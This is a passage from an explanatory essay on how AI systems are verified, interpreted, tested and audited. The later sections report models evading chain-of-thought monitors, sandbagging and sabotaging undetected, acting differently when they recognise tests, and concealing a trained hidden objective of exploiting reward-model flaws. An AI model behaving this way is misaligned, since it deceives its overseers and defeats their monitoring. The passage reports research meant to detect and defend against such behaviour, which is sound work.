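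Language models are far beyond these methods. The competition's closest attempt, safeNLP, tests a small network that classifies sentences, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. An existing language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which the network classifies using 128 hidden units. The proposers reword a sentence in many ways, draw the smallest box that contains all the resulting lists, and ask whether the network gives the same answer throughout the box.

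Nobody verifies the language model in this arrangement. Another rewording could fall outside the box, and most points inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The small network could still be useful as a filter in front of a larger system, as its proposers suggest. Some researchers hope to shorten proofs about larger models by first studying a model's internal workings to learn how it performs its task.

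### When the computer rounds

The proofs usually treat weights and inputs as exact numbers, but a computer rounds to a limited number of digits after each operation, so the order of operations affects the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A network adds up thousands of numbers, and different processors may add them in different orders.

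In 2021, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard of MIT showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that floating-point error can invalidate a proof of robustness. They adjusted the brightness of a picture until a verifier only just certified an image classifier as robust to small changes in it. They then searched near the edge of the permitted range of changes and found images within it that the running network classified differently. The verifier's method was complete in exact arithmetic, but both the verifier and the network used floating-point arithmetic. Jia and Rinard also constructed a network whose weights made another verifier give a wrong result.

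Katz and colleagues knew of the danger of rounding errors in 2017. Exact arithmetic would have made Reluplex at least ten times slower, so they used rounded numbers, periodically measured the accumulated error, and reset the calculation if the error grew too large. They acknowledged that this increased confidence in the results but did not guarantee them.

The competition's organisers met a related problem in 2025, when some counterexamples violated a requirement on one machine but not on another. They scored the tools twice, once strictly and once ignoring differences smaller than a millionth. With the tolerance, the number of answers they counted as wrong or unsupported rose from 2 to 20 for a tool called CORA. For the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues specified a reference version of the software on which every counterexample must work. They accept that a case very close to the boundary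 may still give a different result elsewhere.

Verifiers can deal with rounding by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that the true value stays between them. PyRAT, which came third in both years, does this when it runs on an ordinary processor. An engineer can also leave a margin. If the robot must not exceed 40 centimetres per second, she can use the tool to prove a limit of 39, provided she knows that rounding on the robot's computer cannot add more than 1 centimetre per second. Hoare's condition that the hardware must behave as the reasoning assumes therefore covers rounding too.

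### No formula for a pedestrian

Even with perfect arithmetic, a much larger gap remains, because nobody can define the region X of all images that show a pedestrian as a condition on pixels. Local robustness avoids this problem by starting from photographs that a person has already labelled, so it covers only images very close to those photographs.

Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe how the gap affects proofs about moving machines. In their example, a car at position x approaches a stop sign at position m with speed v, and can brake at a rate b. It can still stop in time as long as

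v² ≤ 2b(m − x).

A proof can show that a controller preserves this condition however long the car drives. But the proof takes m as given, while a real car has to find the sign in a camera image. Fulton and colleagues suggest stating requirements that follow from what the machine has to do, even where nobody can define correct vision in general. For example, an object should not vanish from one image to the next, and a change in the light should not change its detected position.

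Another approach replaces the camera with an image generator, a second network trained to draw what the camera would see. In one of the competition's problems, an aircraft steers along a taxiway by camera. The combined network takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading and two numbers that vary the scenery. The generator draws a picture from these, and the controller steers by it. The engineer can then specify the range of inputs to check in physical terms, such as "up to a metre left of the line". But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can draw, so it does not cover snow if the generator was never trained to draw it.

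*Perception contracts* limit how wrong the network may be, instead of defining what things look like. Sayan Mitra and his colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign developed them, and Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains the idea. The engineer first proves that the controller keeps the vehicle safe as long as the error in what it perceives stays within a certain band. She then has to establish that the network's errors do stay within that band.

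Suppose the delivery robot moves at 1 metre per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It needs v²/(2b), or half a metre, to stop. If the camera network's distance estimate is never wrong by more than 20 centimetres, braking when the estimate falls to 70 centimetres keeps the robot safe, ignoring reaction time. The controller can be simple enough to prove correct, and nobody has to know how the network estimates distance.

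Mitra's team used this approach for cars that keep to a lane and for aircraft that land automatically. In early 2024 the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing it for landing drones on an aircraft carrier, and Boeing planned to try it on an experimental aircraft.

The second part of the argument is weaker than the first. According to Nautilus, Mitra's team gives a statistical guarantee of whether, and to what degree, a network stays within the band. That guarantee depends on the conditions the test images cover. In front of the glass door, the robot's network may estimate 10 metres when the true distance is 50 centimetres. If nobody tested it near glass, the measured error band will be far too narrow, and the proof about the controller will rest on a false assumption. The contract states that assumption precisely, so engineers know which error to measure.

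### A controller and its surroundings over time

A controller can cause an accident through a series of decisions that are each within its limits. *Reachability analysis* therefore tracks the controller and a model of its surroundings over successive decisions. It starts with the set of all situations the machine might begin in, works out every command the network could give in them, and then works out every situation that could follow. It repeats the calculation from each new set. The machine is safe for as long as none of these sets contains an unsafe situation.

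Small errors in the bounds accumulate. Suppose the delivery robot starts 100 to 110 centimetres from a wall, and a tool has proved that in each cycle the network moves it forward by between 20 and 30 per cent of the remaining distance. The robot can never reach the wall, because at least 70 per cent of the distance remains after each cycle. With plain intervals, however, the first move is between 20 and 33 centimetres, so the remaining distance appears to be between 100 − 33 = 67 and 110 − 20 = 90 centimetres.

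The lower figure combines the shortest starting distance with a move that is possible only from the longest one. The same mistake recurs in every cycle:

| Cycle | Distance from plain intervals (cm) | Distance that can really occur (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 to 110 | 100 to 110 |
| 1 | 67 to 90 | 70 to 88 |
| 2 | 40 to 77 | 49 to 70 |
| 3 | 17 to 69 | 34 to 56 |
| 4 | −4 to 65 | 24 to 45 |

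After four cycles, the interval method reports a possible collision that cannot happen. Tools such as CORA reduce this error by representing sets as shapes that record how the command depends on the distance, much as linear bounds do inside a network. The shapes grow more complicated with every cycle, so the tools occasionally have to simplify them, and each simplification adds some error back.

These tools have their own competition. According to *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*, five tools attempted 12 problems in 2024, and returning tools ran up to ten times faster than before. In 2026 the competition had four tools and again 12 problems. A typical result still covers a fixed period, such as the few seconds a car spends adjusting its distance from the one in front.

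To prove that a controller stays safe for unlimited time, engineers need something like the loop invariant in a program proof. A *safety certificate* is a function that marks out a set of safe situations, and the engineer proves that the controller's next step never leads out of that set. Engineers can train a network to propose the certificate and use a verifier to check it. In competition problems of this kind, two to six numbers describe the machine completely, and the verifier checks their whole range, not just the area around a few examples.

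These proofs depend on a correct model of the surroundings. Fulton and colleagues point out that the designer has to know how the vehicle responds to each command and what every other driver or pedestrian might do. A wet floor that halves the delivery robot's braking power would invalidate the proof even if the network had no fault. If engineers cannot prove enough about a network in advance, they can put a runtime monitor around it.

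### Replacing the network with a decision tree

Engineers can also use a network to train a program that is easier to check, then use that program in the finished machine instead of the network. In 2018, Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama presented a method called VIPER in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. It produces a *decision tree*, a program that applies a series of tests, such as whether the ball is to the left of the paddle, and chooses an action based on the results. Each branch corresponds to a simple region of inputs, so a tool can check the tree without the many splits a network requires.

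VIPER trains the tree to imitate a network that has already learned the task. A tree trained only on the network's own games makes slightly different mistakes from the network and soon reaches situations that never came up in those games. VIPER therefore lets the tree play, records the action the network would take in each situation the tree reaches, and trains the tree again on those actions. It gives more weight to situations in which a wrong move would hurt performance more, which it can estimate from the scores the network assigns to each action.

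The trees performed as well as the networks they copied in the video game Pong, a simplified version of Pong, and a task of balancing a pole on a cart. On a harder task, controlling the joints of a simulated running animal, a tree with thousands of nodes scored a few per cent below its network. The trees also allowed useful proofs. In the simplified Pong, the check first found a starting position from which the tree would miss the ball. After making the paddle slightly longer, Bastani and his colleagues proved that the tree never loses.

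The performance loss was small because these tasks suit decision trees. The trees received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as numbers, not the picture on the screen. A tree that tested individual pixels would need an enormous number of branches, and its tests would mean nothing to a reader. VIPER could therefore replace the part of the delivery robot that decides how fast to drive, but the robot would still need a network to find the obstacles.

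## Reading the internal workings of trained models

In *mechanistic interpretability*, researchers try to recover the steps by which a trained neural network, such as the one that finds obstacles for the delivery robot, computes its answers. They study its weights and its *activations*, the values its units take while it processes an input. If they succeed, they can predict how the network will behave on inputs nobody has tried.

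Single units are usually hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is *superposition*, in which a model represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units. Researchers therefore look for *features*, patterns of activation that match something a person can name. They trace how features influence one another, and call the connected parts behind a behaviour a *circuit*. To test a circuit, they intervene on it, for example by switching a feature off, and check whether the output changes as they expected.

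### A circuit that counts brackets

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, which left far fewer connections to trace.

In one task, the model had to finish a list. Python encloses lists in square brackets, so a simple list ends with "]" and a list inside another list ends with "]]". The model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and its *attention heads* bring information forward from earlier tokens. The researchers found a circuit with three steps:

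1. A few internal values respond to each opening bracket.
2. An attention head averages this response over all the text so far, and the model uses the average as its measure of nesting depth.
3. A second head compares the average with a threshold. Above the threshold, the model writes "]]".

An automatic method found the circuit for each task, meaning the components that mattered, by freezing the others at their average activation. The researchers confirmed across their tasks that the circuits worked with everything else frozen, and that removing them from an otherwise intact model badly damaged its performance.

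The explanation also predicted mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly writes "]]". In a nested list of forty tokens, the same two brackets give only 0.05, so the model should wrongly write "]". The model did make this mistake when the researchers tried long nested lists. They also made it write "]]" after a simple list by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, whose weights were mostly not zero.

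A tester who tried only short lists would have missed this fault. However, Gao and colleagues hand-picked circuits that seemed simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. The bracket circuit's main components also have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so understanding how they help close lists is not enough to know everything they do.

### Shorter proofs from a known mechanism

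Understanding a mechanism can also reduce the computation needed for exhaustive checking. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model had one layer with a single attention head. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to try them all, and the models averaged 99.92 per cent accuracy across them.

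All 151 models work in much the same way. The head gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of a number one smaller, then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. Given 5, 40, 12 and 9, it puts almost all its weight on 40. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about one input in 7,000 contains nothing larger. The order of the numbers has almost no effect, and neither does a *direct path* that carries the last number straight to the output.

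Gross and colleagues used this knowledge to prove minimum accuracies for each model. The table gives averages over all 151.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers and assume the worst of each group | 2 million | 70.2% |

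The first proof, by *brute force*, requires no understanding of the model, but the number of inputs to check grows very quickly. With ten numbers instead of four, there would be about 10¹⁸ inputs.

The second proof relies on how the head mixes the contributions of the numbers. If the model picks 40 when the other places hold only 5s, and also when they hold only 12s, then it picks 40 when they hold some of each. To cover the input (5, 40, 12, 9), the proof checks simpler inputs such as (5, 40, 5, 9) and (12, 40, 12, 9). There are only about 87,000 combinations of a largest number, a last number and a smaller number that fills the remaining places. The proof also assumes the worst about the order of the numbers, which saves more work but lowers the accuracy it can guarantee.

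The third proof assumes that all fillers far enough below the largest number make the most harmful contribution any of them could, rather than checking each filler separately. If the model might fail in that hypothetical worst case, the proof counts the whole group as wrong. It can therefore show that fewer of the models' answers are correct, even though the models' accuracy hasn't changed.

Part of the skill in writing these proofs is avoiding worst cases that cannot occur. Suppose a score is the sum f(x, y) + g(y, z). A short proof can use the lowest value of each term separately, but those two values may require different values of y, in which case they cannot occur together. If g depends mostly on y, the researchers average it over z, add that average to f, and bound only the small remainder separately. Without this trick, the third proof guarantees only 34.9 per cent.

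Gross and colleagues built 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. They also measured how much each proof left unexplained by counting the values someone would still have to observe to fully describe the model's behaviour. Brute force leaves about a billion, the second proof about 16,000, and the third about 8,000. Among proofs of similar length, guarantees tended to be stronger for models that followed the simple weighting rule more closely. Researchers can therefore use a proof to grade an explanation of the mechanism, because a false or incomplete explanation leads to a poor bound.

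The main obstacle is error that nobody can explain. The head's weighting rule comes from multiplying several matrices (tables of weights). Replacing the final product with a simple rule causes little error. But when the researchers simplified each matrix separately, they had to assume that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. For example, if a hundred components each add an error of 1 in a random direction, the total is usually around 10, but without information about the directions, a proof has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. This would be a serious problem for large models, where errors pass through many layers.

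Later work extended the method to other small models. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used it to compare rival explanations of networks that combine symmetries, such as those of a tetrahedron. Its own explanation gave stronger guarantees from shorter proofs, which is better evidence than a researcher's sense that an explanation is right. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) covered a type of layer that Gross's transformers lacked and that earlier studies of clock-arithmetic networks had not explained. Both papers study tasks in which exact mathematical rules determine the correct answer.

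### Which parts belong to the circuit

Two researchers can find different circuits for the same behaviour, and both can be right. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate this with a toy network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Its six components produce

x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0,

where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six with ⊕. Equal values cancel, so the output is always x₂.

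A researcher who removes components one at a time may stop with the first three left, since removing any one of them changes the output. But the second and third cancel each other, so the first alone would have been enough. Another researcher may settle on the second and fourth, because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) also equals x₂ and neither component works alone. Both researchers predict the output correctly on every input, but they explain differently how the network produces it. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes this as perhaps the greatest challenge in finding circuits.

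Choosing the smallest circuit would settle some of these disagreements, but a network with 50 components has about 10¹⁵ possible subsets. In a 2025 study of the search's computational complexity, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proposed a much weaker target that takes little computation to find. A *quasi-minimal* circuit reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one component that it cannot do without. The number of checks a binary search needs to find one grows only with the logarithm of the network's size, so a network of 1,000 components takes about 10 checks. Ensuring that every component is necessary can take on the order of a million checks for a network of that size.

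Hadad and colleagues found a way to search for the smallest circuit by finding small sets of components that, when disrupted, break every circuit that leaves them out. The final step is NP-complete, like checking a ReLU network, but existing tools often solve it in practice.

Each check is also difficult. Researchers usually compare a circuit with the full model on a sample of inputs, but Hadad and colleagues used the verifier α,β-CROWN to compare them over whole ranges of inputs. On four sets of images, the circuits found by sampling stayed faithful to the full model throughout the range in only 9.5 to 46.5 per cent of cases. The verified circuits did so in every case and were only slightly larger. Finding one took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second by sampling. Like other proofs of local robustness, these cover only small changes to the chosen images and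 work only for networks small enough for a verifier to handle.

### How much of a large model researchers can explain

For language models in everyday use, researchers settle for partial explanations of single answers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method Anthropic applied to its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers train a *replacement model*, which imitates some of the original's layers using millions of features that people can try to name. For a given prompt, they draw a graph of how the active features influence one another and the answer. In one example, features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" promote the words' first letters, which together lead the model to complete an acronym with "DAG".

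The replacement is far from exact. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the best version chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test left out the easiest cases by using only prompts on which the original was right but not very confident. When studying a single prompt, the researchers add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret these terms. In a representative graph, named features accounted for about 80 per cent of the input to the important parts. The score was 61 per cent on a stricter measure, which rewards explanations that are complete from prompt to answer.

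These figures show how much influence passes through features, but people may still misunderstand what the features do. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled some features even for simple addition. They thought one responded to any sum ending in 5, when it actually responds to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. They found the mistake because they could test the feature on every pair of two-digit numbers, but nobody can test every relevant input for a feature that seems to represent honesty.

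The graphs also leave out how the model decides which earlier tokens to use. In one example, the model correctly answers "B" to a multiple-choice question that gives three dates for the end of the Second World War. The graph shows that it picked out option B, but not how it determined that 1945 was the right date. Anthropic's researchers estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

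Researchers have also tested the graphs by changing a feature and checking whether the original model responds as predicted. The predictions were fairly accurate one layer later but much less accurate many layers later, as Gross and colleagues' experience with accumulating errors would suggest.

Sparse models are easier to understand because they need no replacement model. Gao and colleagues give a complete diagram, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, of how one model chooses a single or double quotation mark to close quoted text. On average, circuits in their sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many individual weights in such models, unlike those in ordinary models, have a meaning that people can state.

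Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable systems. They have also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with a translation between their activations. When they changed a feature for the type of quotation mark in the sparse model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other type. This suggests sparse models could help explain ordinary ones, but the evidence so far comes from small models and simple tasks.

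### Reasoning that models write down

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Reading these steps is much easier than tracing circuits, and another program can scan them for signs that the model is planning something it shouldn't. But a model can reach an answer for reasons it does not write down. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and elsewhere described this monitoring as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

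On 3 September 2026, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being caught, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected.

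These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide what it was doing. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and in other tests Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules. But such tests are reassuring only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, and one reason to read its reasoning was to check this. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

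The design of future models could make the problem worse. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes concern about Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times before producing a token, so more of the reasoning can happen in activations instead of text. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

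Activations can sometimes reveal what the written reasoning leaves out. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, presented Anthropic's *Jacobian lens*, which lists the words that a model's current activations dispose it to say, now or later. At each layer, the researchers measure how a small change in the activations h would change the final activations h_final, from which the model calculates its next token. They average this effect over a thousand texts and all later positions:

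J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying the current activations by J gives an estimate of the final activations they tend to produce. The model's usual output step then turns this estimate into a ranked list of words. Averaging separates a general tendency to produce a word from the effect of one particular text.

When the researchers asked a model to count to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In a model they had trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", signs that the model had recognised a test. When the researchers suppressed these signs, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways it had not before.

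Finding the word "trick" is a good reason to investigate a model, but its absence proves little, because the basic lens covers only concepts that fit into a single token and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. The lens also cannot show most of the model's features. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the part it does show, the model could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, though it struggled with more complex reasoning.

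### Whether interpretability can give assurance

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, hopes that explanations of a model's workings can eventually show that it is safe. The group's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, and to train the model until that estimate is acceptably low. The estimate would come from the model's internal structure instead of many trial runs. This could matter most for faults too rare to show up in tests.

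ARC's approach also avoids the worst-case assumptions that ruined some of Gross and colleagues' proofs, since an estimate can treat unexplained errors as random. This makes it weaker than a proof, because an estimate that a failure is very unlikely does not rule out a forbidden run, and it may be badly wrong if the errors are not random. An attacker could also search for the rare inputs on which the model fails. ARC wants its estimates to withstand such attempts, which is one of the hardest parts of the plan.

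Others doubt that large models have explanations that people could use in this way. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that methods that worked on artificially simple models failed on real ones, and that different teams mapping the same model got different results. Gao and colleagues admit that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description captures. If so, interpretability would still be useful as one source of evidence among several. The results on large models so far support this more modest view, because even the best explanations leave out parts of the computation that could change the answer.

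The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has released *AlgZoo*, a set of very small models on which researchers can test the ambitious view. The models are networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers), trained on tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. According to a summary of *AlgZoo*, the largest model that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) proposes the intermediate goal of estimating a model's average error from its weights alone, at least as accurately as running the model on sample inputs with the same amount of computation. Hilton reports that even this can be surprisingly difficult for models with only dozens to hundreds of parameters.

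## What tests and outside audits can establish

A tester can run a system on sample inputs and count its mistakes without understanding how it works, whether it is a hand-written program, a neural network or an agent. This is the oldest way to inspect a machine, and ARC hopes to match it by studying weights. If the system makes no mistakes, the tester can use statistics to estimate how strong that evidence is, provided that the system behaves in use as it did in the tests.

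### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in each trial with an unknown probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence looks for the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

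Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a tester sees no failures in n trials, she can report 3/n as an upper limit on the true failure rate, because a higher rate would have given her a better than 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

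If the delivery robot makes 1,000 deliveries without hitting anyone, its collision rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. At 200 deliveries a day, that limit still allows about four collisions a week. Showing that the robot hits someone less than once a year would take about three years of deliveries at that pace without a collision. Software that many people use at once can fail more times a day, even after more tests. A language-model agent that has passed 10,000 tests and then handles a million requests a day could still fail 300 times a day.

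### Driving 275 million miles

Human drivers in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they cause no more deaths per mile. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died along the way, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim.

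Measuring the death rate takes much longer than putting an upper limit on it. To estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20 per cent, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths. That would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars would have to drive even further, because deaths would be rarer. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so around 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to set the equivalent limit for them. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the safety of driverless cars by test-driving alone before selling them.

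Ten years later, one company has almost reached their figure by carrying paying passengers. Through June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly around Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
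|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

This is strong evidence about crashes with injuries. Waymo publishes the comparison itself, but it counts its own crashes from reports that American regulators require, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. It adjusts the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The adjustment doesn't account for the time of day, and the human figure for ordinary injuries includes an estimate of the 32 per cent of crashes that nobody reports to the police. None of the cities gets much snow. The benefit varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars have 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 per cent fewer when one vehicle runs into the back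 of another.

The record does not settle the question about deaths. Waymo acknowledges that it still has too few miles for a meaningful comparison, and it counts deaths together with serious injuries. Even 275 million miles would be enough only if nobody had died. The record also combines results from different versions of the system, because Waymo keeps changing its software and hardware. To decide whether a new version is ready, Waymo uses a *safety case*, a structured argument that combines test results with other evidence. It can confirm that judgement from the road record only after the new version has carried passengers, the delay Wiener worried about.

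### When use does not resemble testing

The rule of three assumes that failures are as likely in use as in tests. A robot may make 1,000 trips along one corridor without meeting a glass door, and such similar trips are also far from independent. Remote Agent's 3,000 runs on Earth without a deadlock would put the upper limit on the deadlock rate at one in a thousand, yet a deadlock occurred on its first day in control of the spacecraft. Attackers also break the assumption, because they choose the inputs most likely to cause a failure instead of drawing them at random.

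Testers of AI models have the same difficulty. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, says that test results reveal little about a model outside the settings in which it was tested. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that many early evaluations treated a model as a chatbot and graded its answers to questions. An agent's results depend on its tools, what it finds while it works, and any other agents involved. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each of these makes the results vary more.

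Testing can fail altogether when a system can tell that it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests for years while emitting far more nitrogen oxides on the road than the law allowed, because their engine software recognised official tests and behaved differently during them. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring emissions on the road, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in 2015. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) then established how the deception worked by analysing the firmware, the program stored in the engine's control unit. They examined about 900 versions of such firmware, including some from another manufacturer, and found a possible defeat device in more than 400.

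More official tests would have lengthened the clean record and shrunk the limit of 3/n towards zero, but that limit applied only to cars on a test stand. Reading the program worked better. People had written it, so an analyst could find the conditions that triggered the change, whereas a trained network has no line of code that states such conditions.

A language model can behave differently in tests without anyone programming it to. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained experimental versions of two OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding information that a task called for. One model, o3, took covert actions in 13 per cent of the tests before the training and 0.4 per cent afterwards. But the models also wrote more and more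 often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Further experiments showed that models took fewer covert actions when they believed this than when they did not. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

Most of the fall from 13 to 0.4 per cent may still be real, and a model that mentions a test does not always behave differently because of it. But nobody can calculate how much to discount the result, because nobody knows how the models behave when they are sure that no one is testing them. Anthropic's Jacobian lens can show some signs of test recognition that a model does not write down, but it misses others.

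MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot at Google DeepMind in which the company could not see the evaluator's prompts. Hiding the prompts prevents developers from preparing a model for particular questions, but the model still has to read them and may recognise that they are a test.

### Levels of access

An outside auditor who suspects that a system behaves differently in tests can try to look inside it. How far she can look depends on what its owner gives her. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access:

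| Access | What the auditor receives | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's outputs for inputs she chooses | Run tests and search for harmful inputs by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Use that information to guide the search |
| De facto white-box | Permission to run any analysis on the system, but not to copy its weights | Trace internal mechanisms, calculate which changes to an input would do most harm, and train the model further |
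| White-box | The complete system, including its weights | All of this, and keep a copy |
| Outside-the-box | Source code, training data, documents and the company's own test results | Trace faults to their origin and design better tests |

Black-box and white-box access are the two ends of a scale, but outside-the-box access is separate from it. An auditor can have every weight of a model without knowing what data its developers trained it on. An auditor with black-box access to the delivery robot discovers its problem with glass only if she thinks to drive it towards some. With white-box access, she can calculate which small changes to an image make the network miss an obstacle. If she also has the training data, she can search it for pictures of glass doors and find that there are none.

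Casper and colleagues explain that an auditor who has only queried a model may wrongly conclude that it lacks a dangerous skill that a little extra training would reveal. If every harmful request fails, she also may not know whether the model refused or a filter blocked the answer. This matters because another company could later use the same model without the filter.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit because it provides evidence about the actual system instead of its paperwork. Black-box access also works on systems of any internal design. But the paper goes too far in treating the results of black-box audits as guaranteed to reflect how a system behaves in practice. Volkswagen's cars passed the official emissions tests, which were black-box audits, but polluted more on the road.

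Companies have reasons to limit access, since anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards. Casper and colleagues say auditors can run their analyses through a restricted interface, or in a secure room, without taking a copy away. Secrecy is a reason to control what auditors take away, but shallow audits are still less informative than deep ones. Casper and colleagues also cite Google's 2021 claim to European lawmakers that checking a system's inputs and outputs would always be better than direct access to its source code, which they call unsubstantiated.

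### Auditing games

Researchers can measure how much access helps auditors by hiding a fault in a model and asking them to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. One team trained a language model to pursue a secret objective, getting high scores from *reward models*, the automatic graders that developers use in training. The team first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 flaws in these graders, such as giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. It then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws and to conceal this. The model also began to exploit flaws that the documents described but that it had not been trained to exploit, which suggested that it had acquired a general objective and not just a set of habits.

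Four other teams knew nothing about this and had up to three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model and failed to find it. The successful teams searched the training data, used interpretability tools to trace what the model represented, and prompted it in unusual ways, for example by having it write the user's part of a conversation.

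The result supports the case for deeper access, but four teams are a small sample. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the game doesn't show which mattered more. Teams with the training data could also search it for the invented documents, but a real model may acquire a bad objective without any document that describes it.

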